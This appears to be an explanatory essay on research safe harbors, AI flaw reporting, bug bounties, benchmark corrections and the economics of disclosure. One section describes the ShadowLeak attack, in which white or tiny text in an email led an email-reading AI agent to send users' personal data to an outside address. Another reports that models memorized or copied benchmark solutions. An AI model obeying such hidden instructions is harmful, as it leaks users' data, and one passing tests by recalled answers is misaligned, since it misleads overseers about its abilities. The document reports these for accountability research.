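In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises, which they called a legal and a technical safe harbor. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that the letter's recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney.

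Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows published rules, and it waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. The rules require researchers to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves under their policies at the time. A company can't waive criminal law, so a researcher who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material could still face prosecution.

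A promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who has lost the account needed for the work. Under the technical safe harbor, a company also promises not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. The proposal offers two ways to do this:

- A university or nonprofit decides who gets access. The company can trace requests to that organization, which answers for any misuse.
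- Researchers register their plans in advance. If the company's systems flag an account, staff compare its activity with the plan, and the researcher can appeal a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that malicious users could not gain the protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sells a jailbreak instead of reporting it has broken the rules and can still be sued.

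This answer works well for the legal safe harbor but less well for the technical one. If a model gives somebody instructions for a weapon, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the account. Registration through universities would exclude most impostors, but it could also exclude people like the artist who tested Midjourney. The proposal's supporters concede that the trade-off needs more empirical study. A company could reasonably be generous with tests for bias or plagiarism and much stricter with tests for biological weapons.

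### Who has adopted it?

OpenAI responded first, extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope of that protection remained somewhat unclear. Cohere already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if the tester reported any harmful output. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts.

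A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. It covers research on any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than security research. A company that adopts it exempts such research from conflicting terms of service, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and offers some help if someone else sues.

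The statement provides most of the legal safe harbor, but it doesn't say who decides whether research was in good faith or promise to restore a suspended account. It also binds only the company that adopts it, so a researcher who tests a customer-service bot built on another developer's model could have the bot maker's promise and still be at risk from the developer. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

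No major developer appears to have adopted the full technical safe harbor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, even though companies can usually fix them once they know about them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a safe harbor indicator, which Wan and colleagues define by whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. A developer could therefore earn the point with a clear policy that offers weak protection.

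### Telling every company that a flaw affects

Researchers who have permission to look for flaws may still not know whom to tell about them. A prompt that breaks one company's model often breaks its competitors' models too, and a flaw in an API may affect every product built on it. In 2024, companies had no standard way to receive reports, and many of the reports they received were of little use, according to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024). For example, somebody might report a trick that works only with a set of questions nobody else would guess.

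In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a system modeled on software security. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe how it would work:

1. The researcher fills in a standard report, which names the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For harmful answers, the report should also estimate how often they occur.
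2. A Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to everyone who may need to act, including developers, app makers, companies that host models, and government agencies.
3. The center sets a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws and handles requests to extend it.
4. The public learns of the flaw when the period ends.

Asking how often a behavior occurs is a good way to deal with useless reports. "The model gave bomb instructions" could describe one answer in 10,000 or half of all answers, and a developer should treat these very differently.

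A center also needs to know who uses which model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organizations subscribe to reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

Some of the same researchers have since built a working version of the form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and designed a tool that turns one submission into a report for many recipients. It requires six fields but offers up to 30. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies and databases. The tool doesn't store reports by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

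FLARE-AI saves researchers from filling in the same form many times, but it does less than the proposed center would. It doesn't negotiate deadlines between a researcher and six competing companies, or make any of them respond. The demonstration version also delivered reports to only some organizations, because the others hadn't agreed to receive them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

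### How bug bounties differ

Bug bounties usually pay for reports to a single company, under that company's rules. The main bounties focus on security, while the proposed system would accept reports of nearly any harmful behavior in any developer's model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared four reporting channels run by or for large developers, and not all of these channels pay.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure allowed | Required fields |
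|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI reward program | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 |

Each reporting channel covers only its owner's products. Google recognizes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its reward program, and it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Many researchers the FLARE-AI team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

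The secrecy terms are stricter than the table suggests, because a company can allow disclosure and still control when it happens. Under Anthropic's policy, researchers must notify the company before revealing a flaw to anyone else, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Coordinating is reasonable while the company works on a fix, but a researcher who waits may leave competitors exposed to the same flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

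Rewards are also higher for security flaws than for jailbreaks. OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional security findings to $100,000 in March 2025. Later that year it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer a whole set of dangerous biology questions. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its new safeguards. Both companies chose who could take part in their jailbreak programs, and OpenAI required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak may therefore have to choose between being paid and being free to publish.

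Under the 2025 proposal, developers would open their bounties to safety flaws as well as security flaws. Safety bounties would be harder to administer because people may disagree about whether a piece of medical advice was harmful, whereas a company can usually establish whether an attacker stole a password. Clear rules about which flaws qualify would matter more than the size of the reward.

### A flaw that outsiders got fixed

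Researchers can find security flaws in a company's product without being invited to test it. In 2025 the security firm Radware did this with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search the web and, if the user allows it, read the user's email. In an attack Radware called ShadowLeak, its researchers sent a test account an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. When the account's owner asked Deep Research to summarize the inbox, it followed the hidden instructions, collecting personal details from other emails and sending them to a web address the researchers controlled.

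The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own network wouldn't have seen the theft. Early attempts failed, but Radware said the final version of its attack worked every time.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI through Bugcrowd in June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and Radware published its findings in September. The test that led to the fix needed only an ordinary account and some emails. Radware sells security services, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the attack, but OpenAI acknowledged the flaw.

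In late 2023, outside researchers found that GPT-3.5 would sometimes reveal names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data when asked to repeat a word a thousand times. They worked with OpenAI to fix the problem before publishing their findings, according to *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a WIRED article reprinted by OAIMA.

Both flaws leaked private data, which a developer has strong reasons to stop. These cases are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to findings that its model flatters vulnerable users, because a fix might make the product less popular. ShadowLeak also belonged to a broader class of attacks that use hidden instructions, and blocking one version doesn't prevent others.

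### What happened to social media data

Researchers have depended on the goodwill of social media companies for much longer. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organization set up as an intermediary between the company and researchers. The main dataset described how people viewed and shared links on Facebook.

In August 2021, Facebook separately published a report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the report with the academic dataset and found that the figures didn't match. Facebook then admitted the dataset left out about half of its US users. The dataset included only users whose activity revealed their political leanings, although researchers had understood that it covered everyone. Facebook apologized and called the omission a technical error.

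The omission could easily mislead a study of political news, because people with no visible politics probably read and share different things from other users. An honest intermediary and careful researchers hadn't prevented the mistake. Giglietto could detect it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures on the same subject.

CrowdTangle, which Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and campaigners. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, offers some data that CrowdTangle didn't, but researchers must apply for access and most commercial newsrooms aren't eligible. Twitter offered academics a special API in 2021 and later withdrew it. After Elon Musk bought the company and renamed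 it X, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying it for fear of a lawsuit.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data, so they depend less on companies' goodwill. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants private data to study risks to European society applies to a national regulator. If the regulator approves the researcher and the request, the company has to provide the data, though it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. This procedure opened in October 2025. Companies must also give qualified researchers access to public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

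The comparison with AI developers fails in two ways. Social media researchers mostly need records of what other people saw and did, which only the platform has in full. But researchers who study a model's behavior can produce their own evidence by querying the model, and they can keep a downloaded model even if its developer later becomes less open. For that kind of research, a promise not to ban testers would be more useful than a right to data.

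It is even harder for outsiders to study how people use AI. Chatbot conversations are private, unlike many social media posts, so outsiders can't collect even a rough sample of what users see. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that this gives AI developers more control over research than social media companies have. Researchers can test whether a chatbot would encourage a delusional user, but they need the developer's records to find out how often it has done so.

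## How are mistakes in public evaluations corrected?

A flaw in a test affects the score of every model tested on it, and the correction depends on what was wrong. If the tasks were faulty, someone has to fix them and run the models again. If the scoring method was faulty, recalculating the old results is often enough. If a company's own report was wrong, the company has to correct it and tell the people who relied on it. Several widely quoted benchmarks needed large corrections in 2026. Faulty tasks had often made models look less capable than they were, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making them look more capable.

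### FrontierMath

Epoch AI finished the 300 core problems of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, in February 2025 and added 50 harder "Tier 4" problems that June, according to systems-analysis.ru. In an early estimate, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

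The final count was higher still, at 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. On June 12, 2026, Epoch corrected 123 core problems and 12 Tier 4 problems, and removed 5 core problems and 7 Tier 4 problems, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. By then, the core set had been complete for more than 15 months and Tier 4 for almost a year.

The low estimate mattered because Epoch had used it in an argument about the limits of AI. Epoch thought that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models of the time. It subtracted 10% for errors from the remaining 30% and concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach. Since 42% of the problems contain errors, faulty problems could account for all of that 30%, so the argument no longer shows that any sound problem was too hard.

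FrontierMath scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch added new scores for a selection of notable models and kept the old version available, so anyone comparing scores from different years has to check which version each one used. Epoch's 10% for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 came from the faulty problems and was probably too low, although the same errors presumably affected OpenAI's own claim of 25%. If even two of the 50 original Tier 4 answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 96%, which is less than OpenAI now claims for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set.

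### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and kept 500.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI published an audit of its own dataset. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes how at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or 82 problems:

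- In 49, the tests demanded details of the solution that the task didn't require. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them.
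- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, where faults are most likely. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

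Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the task description didn't, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for at least some tasks, so they had evidently seen this material in training.

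Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about the same as the industry's progress over the previous six months, when the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. This shows that a gain of that size could reveal little about programming ability. It doesn't prove that the progress came from memory, because older models may have passed some of the same tasks.

Strict tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, by amounts that differ between models, so adding a constant can't correct the old scores. OpenAI left the old scores unchanged, stopped reporting new ones, and recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

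### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI later also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. After the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, the company checked the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the set. Human engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The deeper review covered only the flagged tasks, so any faults the filter missed would raise the figure.

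"Broken" covers faults with opposite effects. A good solution may fail because a test is too strict, or because a description is misleading or omits something the tests require. But if a test is too lax, an incomplete solution may pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10.3 points, or about 75 tasks, from broken ones. Lax tests can't explain all of these passes. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound and about 69 are mainly too lax. A model that passed all of them would have 551 passes, but a score of 80.3% means 587. At least 36 passes must have come from tasks with some other main fault, such as a requirement that the description didn't mention. With the agents' lower counts,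 the minimum is 26.

A model might pass such a task legitimately by guessing from the conventions of the surrounding code, or it might already know the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

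With a score of 80.3%, then, the model could have solved anywhere from about 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them. OpenAI advised developers to examine their results carefully and hoped that others would build new benchmarks, but it didn't repair this one or recalculate any scores.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions. According to Scale AI, one of its creators, it had 3,000 questions at its public release, chosen from 13,000 sent to human experts for review. A later version of the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports 2,500 questions in the set.

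In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that contain no images. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

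Ríos traces the errors to how the organizers selected questions. They wanted questions that the leading models failed, and nearly every question with a wrong official answer meets that criterion, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 90% of the others. The organizers would then accept all of that 5%, plus the 9.5% of submissions that are sound but too hard for the models. About a third of the questions on the finished exam would have wrong official answers.

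As models improve on any benchmark, they solve the sound tasks, and faulty ones make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail. This helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the problems that o3 kept failing, and why errors can remain for a year or more before anyone looks for them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged and revised 1,143. They couldn't settle the remaining 689 and published them separately, with a note on the kind of expert each one needs. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original statement or answer was wrong.

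There were more revisions than wrong official answers. If the whole gain in score came from questions with a wrong statement or answer, and both scores cover the same questions, such questions made up between 18% and 33% of the total. Many of the other revisions may have been to the explanations of answers, since 10 of the 19 kinds of error that Zhai and colleagues recorded occur in those explanations.

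Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions, and they treat this as evidence that their revisions work. This reasoning is partly circular, because models had helped to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so it isn't surprising that their outputs agree with the results. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

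Neither team runs the exam, so neither could replace the official version. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, Zhai and colleagues released their own version, and the original still exists. A score quoted without naming the version is therefore uncertain by 7 to 10 points.

### When a competitor checks the exam

OpenAI develops models that compete on the coding benchmarks it audited. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with the models they tested. A developer is well placed to audit benchmarks because it has thousands of failed attempts and can pay engineers to study them. But it also decides which benchmarks to audit, and which part of each.

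The choice of which tasks to review can bias a correction even if every individual judgment is right. In its first audit, OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests that are too lax, because models pass them. If a benchmark has 50 tasks of each kind, a developer that reviews only failures will remove the strict ones and keep the lax ones. Every model's score will then rise, partly because the lax tasks make up a larger share of the benchmark. OpenAI's second audit avoided this bias by starting with a filter over the whole set.

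A company could also discredit the benchmarks on which its rivals lead, but there is no sign that OpenAI did so. It criticized a dataset it had built itself, and it reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorized some of the answers. Both admissions were against its interest, which makes them more credible.

FrontierMath's auditor, Epoch, was more independent, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Most of the problems are secret, so few outsiders can check Epoch's corrections. But Zhai and colleagues released their verdict on each question, so a rival who thinks they favored Alibaba can look for evidence in the verdicts.

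### METR's curve

METR's correction of March 2026 concerned its method, and the tasks stayed the same. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

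METR meant to choose the values of *h* and β that best fit the results, but until March 3, 2026, its software also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, a technique called regularization, but this one made every curve too shallow.

The error matters most for strong models. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the point where a strong model's success rate falls to 50% lies near the edge of the data, and its estimated position depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The equation then gives *h* = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours. With β = 1, the horizon is 8 hours. With β = 0.9, it is about 9.3 hours, even though the 80% result is the same. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the horizon instead.

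METR corrected the mistake by making the penalty so small that it had no practical effect. This reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. METR had introduced the measure in March 2025, so the mistake may have gone uncorrected for a year.

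METR had kept the results of the old attempts, so it didn't need to run any model again. It refitted the curves and published a chart comparing the old and new values for every model. Its code and raw data are public, so outsiders can check the correction. The March 3 entry in the log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR corrected a regularization mistake, but not which way the results moved or how far. METR (2026) had announced its current set of tasks in January, before the correction, so horizons quoted from that announcement may be too high.

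A corrected figure can still be inaccurate. METR's corrected time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and errors in the estimated length of tasks may inflate the longest horizons by a similar amount. Each of these issues could matter more than the mistake METR fixed, but METR reported the alternatives without adopting them because they depend on judgment and aren't clear mistakes.

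### A new yardstick for ARC-AGI-3

The score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)². At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best human player's action count, and a model could score at most 100% on a level. ARC Prize changed both rules on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

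ARC Prize noticed the problems after people submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The second-best result, which had been the baseline, could therefore reflect luck as well as skill, so ARC Prize now uses the median player's result. In a level that only four or five people finished, the baseline is now the third-best result instead of the second. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player 24, a model that takes 40 now scores 36% instead of 25%.

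The other change lets a player's fast levels offset slow ones. Under the old rule, a player who beat the baseline easily on most levels but fell slightly short on one couldn't make up for it. A level can now earn credit for up to 1.15 times the baseline's efficiency, though the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

These were reasonable design changes more than corrections of an error, but ARC Prize didn't carry them through consistently. It said the changes raised scores by half a point for both humans and AI. That can't be true of every model, because three of the four models in the revised paper, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), score below 0.5% even under the new rules. ARC Prize also said a score of 100% means an AI matched the median player on every level, but under the new cap an AI can reach 100% without doing so. One section of the revised paper still describes the second-best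 player as the official baseline.

The paper's table has a similar problem. It gives scores for models "at release", with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first at 0.50% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%. In the March version, Gemini had the best score, with 0.37%. The table does not include a note that both the figures and the leader have changed. This matters little when every model scores below 1%, but it would be misleading in a close contest.

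ARC Prize kept a better record of its updates to the games. It updated 15 of the 25 public games on the same day and listed the old and new version codes for each. Researchers can therefore state exactly which version a model played, although the list doesn't include what changed.

### Changes to a company's own report

Corrections to system cards and risk reports are harder to track than corrections to benchmarks. A developer usually publishes these documents as files on its own website and can replace a file without changing its address. Unless the developer lists and dates its changes, a reader has to find an old copy and compare it with the current one.

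Anthropic's February 2026 risk reports are an exception. Readers can trace how they changed, largely because METR published a separate review of each version.

A useful amendment would include a dated note with both the original and corrected scores. If the developer in the first section only changes 41% to 67% in its system card, new readers will see the right score, but people who read the card earlier won't know that it was wrong.

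A correction may also undermine decisions based on the old score. OpenAI says that results like those on the SWE-bench tests inform its decisions about safety and deployment, but in neither audit does it report revisiting an earlier decision. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Because 82 problems reject correct solutions, an honest model could hardly reach that score however capable it became, and the developer would keep its promise without ever applying the safeguards.

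### What a good correction contains

Readers need to know what was wrong, how many tasks or scores it affected, and which way the results moved. They also need the old version to interpret claims that rest on it. Old scores should be recalculated or clearly labeled. All six organizations or teams explained at least roughly what was wrong, but differed in what they did about the scores.

| Benchmark | Repaired? | Old and new scores for the same models | Treatment of old scores |
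|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Yes | For a selection of models | Kept with the old version |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | No | Left as they were |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | No | Left as they were |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Partly, by outsiders | For eight models | Left as they were |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | For all models | All recalculated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Only an average change | Changed in the paper without a label |

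Only METR recalculated everything and showed the effect on each model. It also had the easiest job, because refitting a curve costs almost nothing. Running old models on new tasks can cost thousands of dollars and is impossible once the developer has withdrawn them.

Benchmark organizers could avoid some of this expense by keeping every answer a model gives. If the official answer to a question was wrong, they can regrade the old answers. If they remove a question, they can leave it out of the old totals. They need to run the model again only if they change the question itself. If the model is no longer available, they can at least label its score as coming from the faulty version of the benchmark.

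## What makes companies disclose, withhold or soften what they know?

According to an economic argument called unraveling, companies should voluntarily disclose nearly everything, because buyers will treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. AI developers disclose less than that, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail for them.

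In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them or be vague, but he can't lie. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer does best to assume that whatever is missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

### Five companies

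Suppose five companies sell products of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own product's quality. Buyers know only that these five qualities exist, so they pay for the average quality of any products they can't tell apart.

If all five companies stay silent, each product sells for 60. The best company can prove its quality and charge 100 instead. The other four products now average 50 in quality, so the company with quality 80 discloses too. The average for the remaining products falls to 40, so the next company discloses. It then falls to 30, and the next one does the same. Only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

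Disclosure may cost something, though. The table shows each company's choice once all the better companies have disclosed.

| Quality | Price if it and all worse companies stay silent | Net price if it discloses at no cost | At a cost of 15 | At a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 85 | 75 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 35, so it stays silent |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 25, so it stays silent | 15, so it stays silent |
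| 20 | 20 | 20, so it doesn't matter | 5, so it stays silent | −5, so it stays silent |

At a cost of 15, the companies with quality 20 and 40 stay silent and sell for 30. At a cost of 25, the company with quality 60 joins them, and all three sell for 40. The worst company's price rises from 20 to 30 to 40 as the cost rises, so it benefits when disclosure is expensive for everyone.

These results also assume that companies start out silent. Companies that already disclose can keep doing so at a cost that would have stopped them from starting. For example, if buyers expect the company with quality 40 to disclose at a cost of 15, they will pay only 20 if it stays silent, so it will prefer to disclose and keep 25. The same is true of the company with quality 60 at a cost of 25.

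### Why AI developers stay silent

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Most reasons AI developers have for withholding information correspond to a failure of one of these assumptions, or of Milgrom's condition that the seller can't lie.

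Disclosure can hurt a company by revealing trade secrets. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company may withhold even fairly good news if publishing it would help competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's November report partly by arguing that the cuts kept rivals from learning how to work faster.

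In the example every company pays the same cost, but a leading developer may have the most valuable secrets and so lose the most by disclosing. Suppose disclosure costs the best company 50 and the others nothing. One stable outcome is that the companies with quality 60 and 80 disclose, while the best company and the two worst stay silent. The silent companies' products average about 53 in quality, more than the 50 the best company would keep by disclosing. In such a market, a reader who treats silence as proof of poor quality will misjudge the best company.

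Lawsuits also give companies a reason to withhold information. Developers disclose little about their training data, and a detailed list of sources would help a copyright owner prove a claim. The New York Times has already sued OpenAI. This motive is a straightforward inference from the companies' interests.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from testing, because a test that finds a danger leaves a record that the company knew about it. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can still withhold what they know when disclosure is free, as long as some companies really don't know their own quality. Suppose five untested companies with an average quality of 60 join the original five. The companies with quality 60, 80 and 100 still disclose. The two worst can now stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from the untested companies, and the seven silent companies have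 an average quality of about 51. Similarly, when a system card gives no result for a dangerous ability, readers can't tell whether the developer found something bad or never looked.

Other omissions persist because readers don't notice them. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually didn't publish their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average. A developer preparing to sell shares has a reason to exploit this inattention, because a high coding score attracts investors and few of them will notice that a risk test is missing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it cut METR's report, though that doesn't prove the sale was the reason. A share sale can also encourage caution, since US securities law penalizes misleading statements and a lawyer may delete an uncertain sentence rather than have to defend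 it.

Developers can also take advantage of readers' inattention by using vague wording. In Milgrom's model, a buyer who hears "quality of at least 40" assumes that it is exactly 40, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. By the same logic, a reader of "very low but not negligible" should assume the highest risk the phrase could reasonably cover. Most readers probably don't, so a developer can benefit from choosing soft words over a number.

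The assumption that buyers can check a claim may not hold when publishing a test could enable misuse. A developer may have a good reason to keep its questions about biological weapons secret, but an outsider can't distinguish it from a developer that keeps them secret because the test was poor. If every company can claim a quality of 100 and nobody can check, buyers will ignore the claims and pay 60 again, and the best company can't prove that it is better. An evaluator who sees the questions in private can solve this problem if readers can trust the evaluator.

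Sometimes every company in an industry prefers to stay silent about the risks of its products. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, none of which wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Similarly, an AI developer that advertises its model as the least likely to help a terrorist reminds customers that other models might help one.

### What Responsible Care achieved

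In 1989, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a joint program called Responsible Care to deal with the industry's bad reputation. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company decided how much. Companies assessed themselves every year, and the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

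In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program's members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that large plants had to file with the US government, rather than the members' self-assessments. The reports covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted for its size and branch of the industry. The program had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

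Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry. In King and Lenox's main comparisons, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which removed fixed differences between companies, showed no significant effect in either direction. The safest conclusion is that there was no evidence that membership helped, not that it did harm.

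The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported that it had joined Responsible Care and then cut its pollution sharply, even if joining had made no difference. Judging the effect of joining requires the comparison with non-members.

King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported emissions more carefully. They also acknowledge that their models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement. The study measured only emissions, so members may have improved more in other areas, such as emergency planning.

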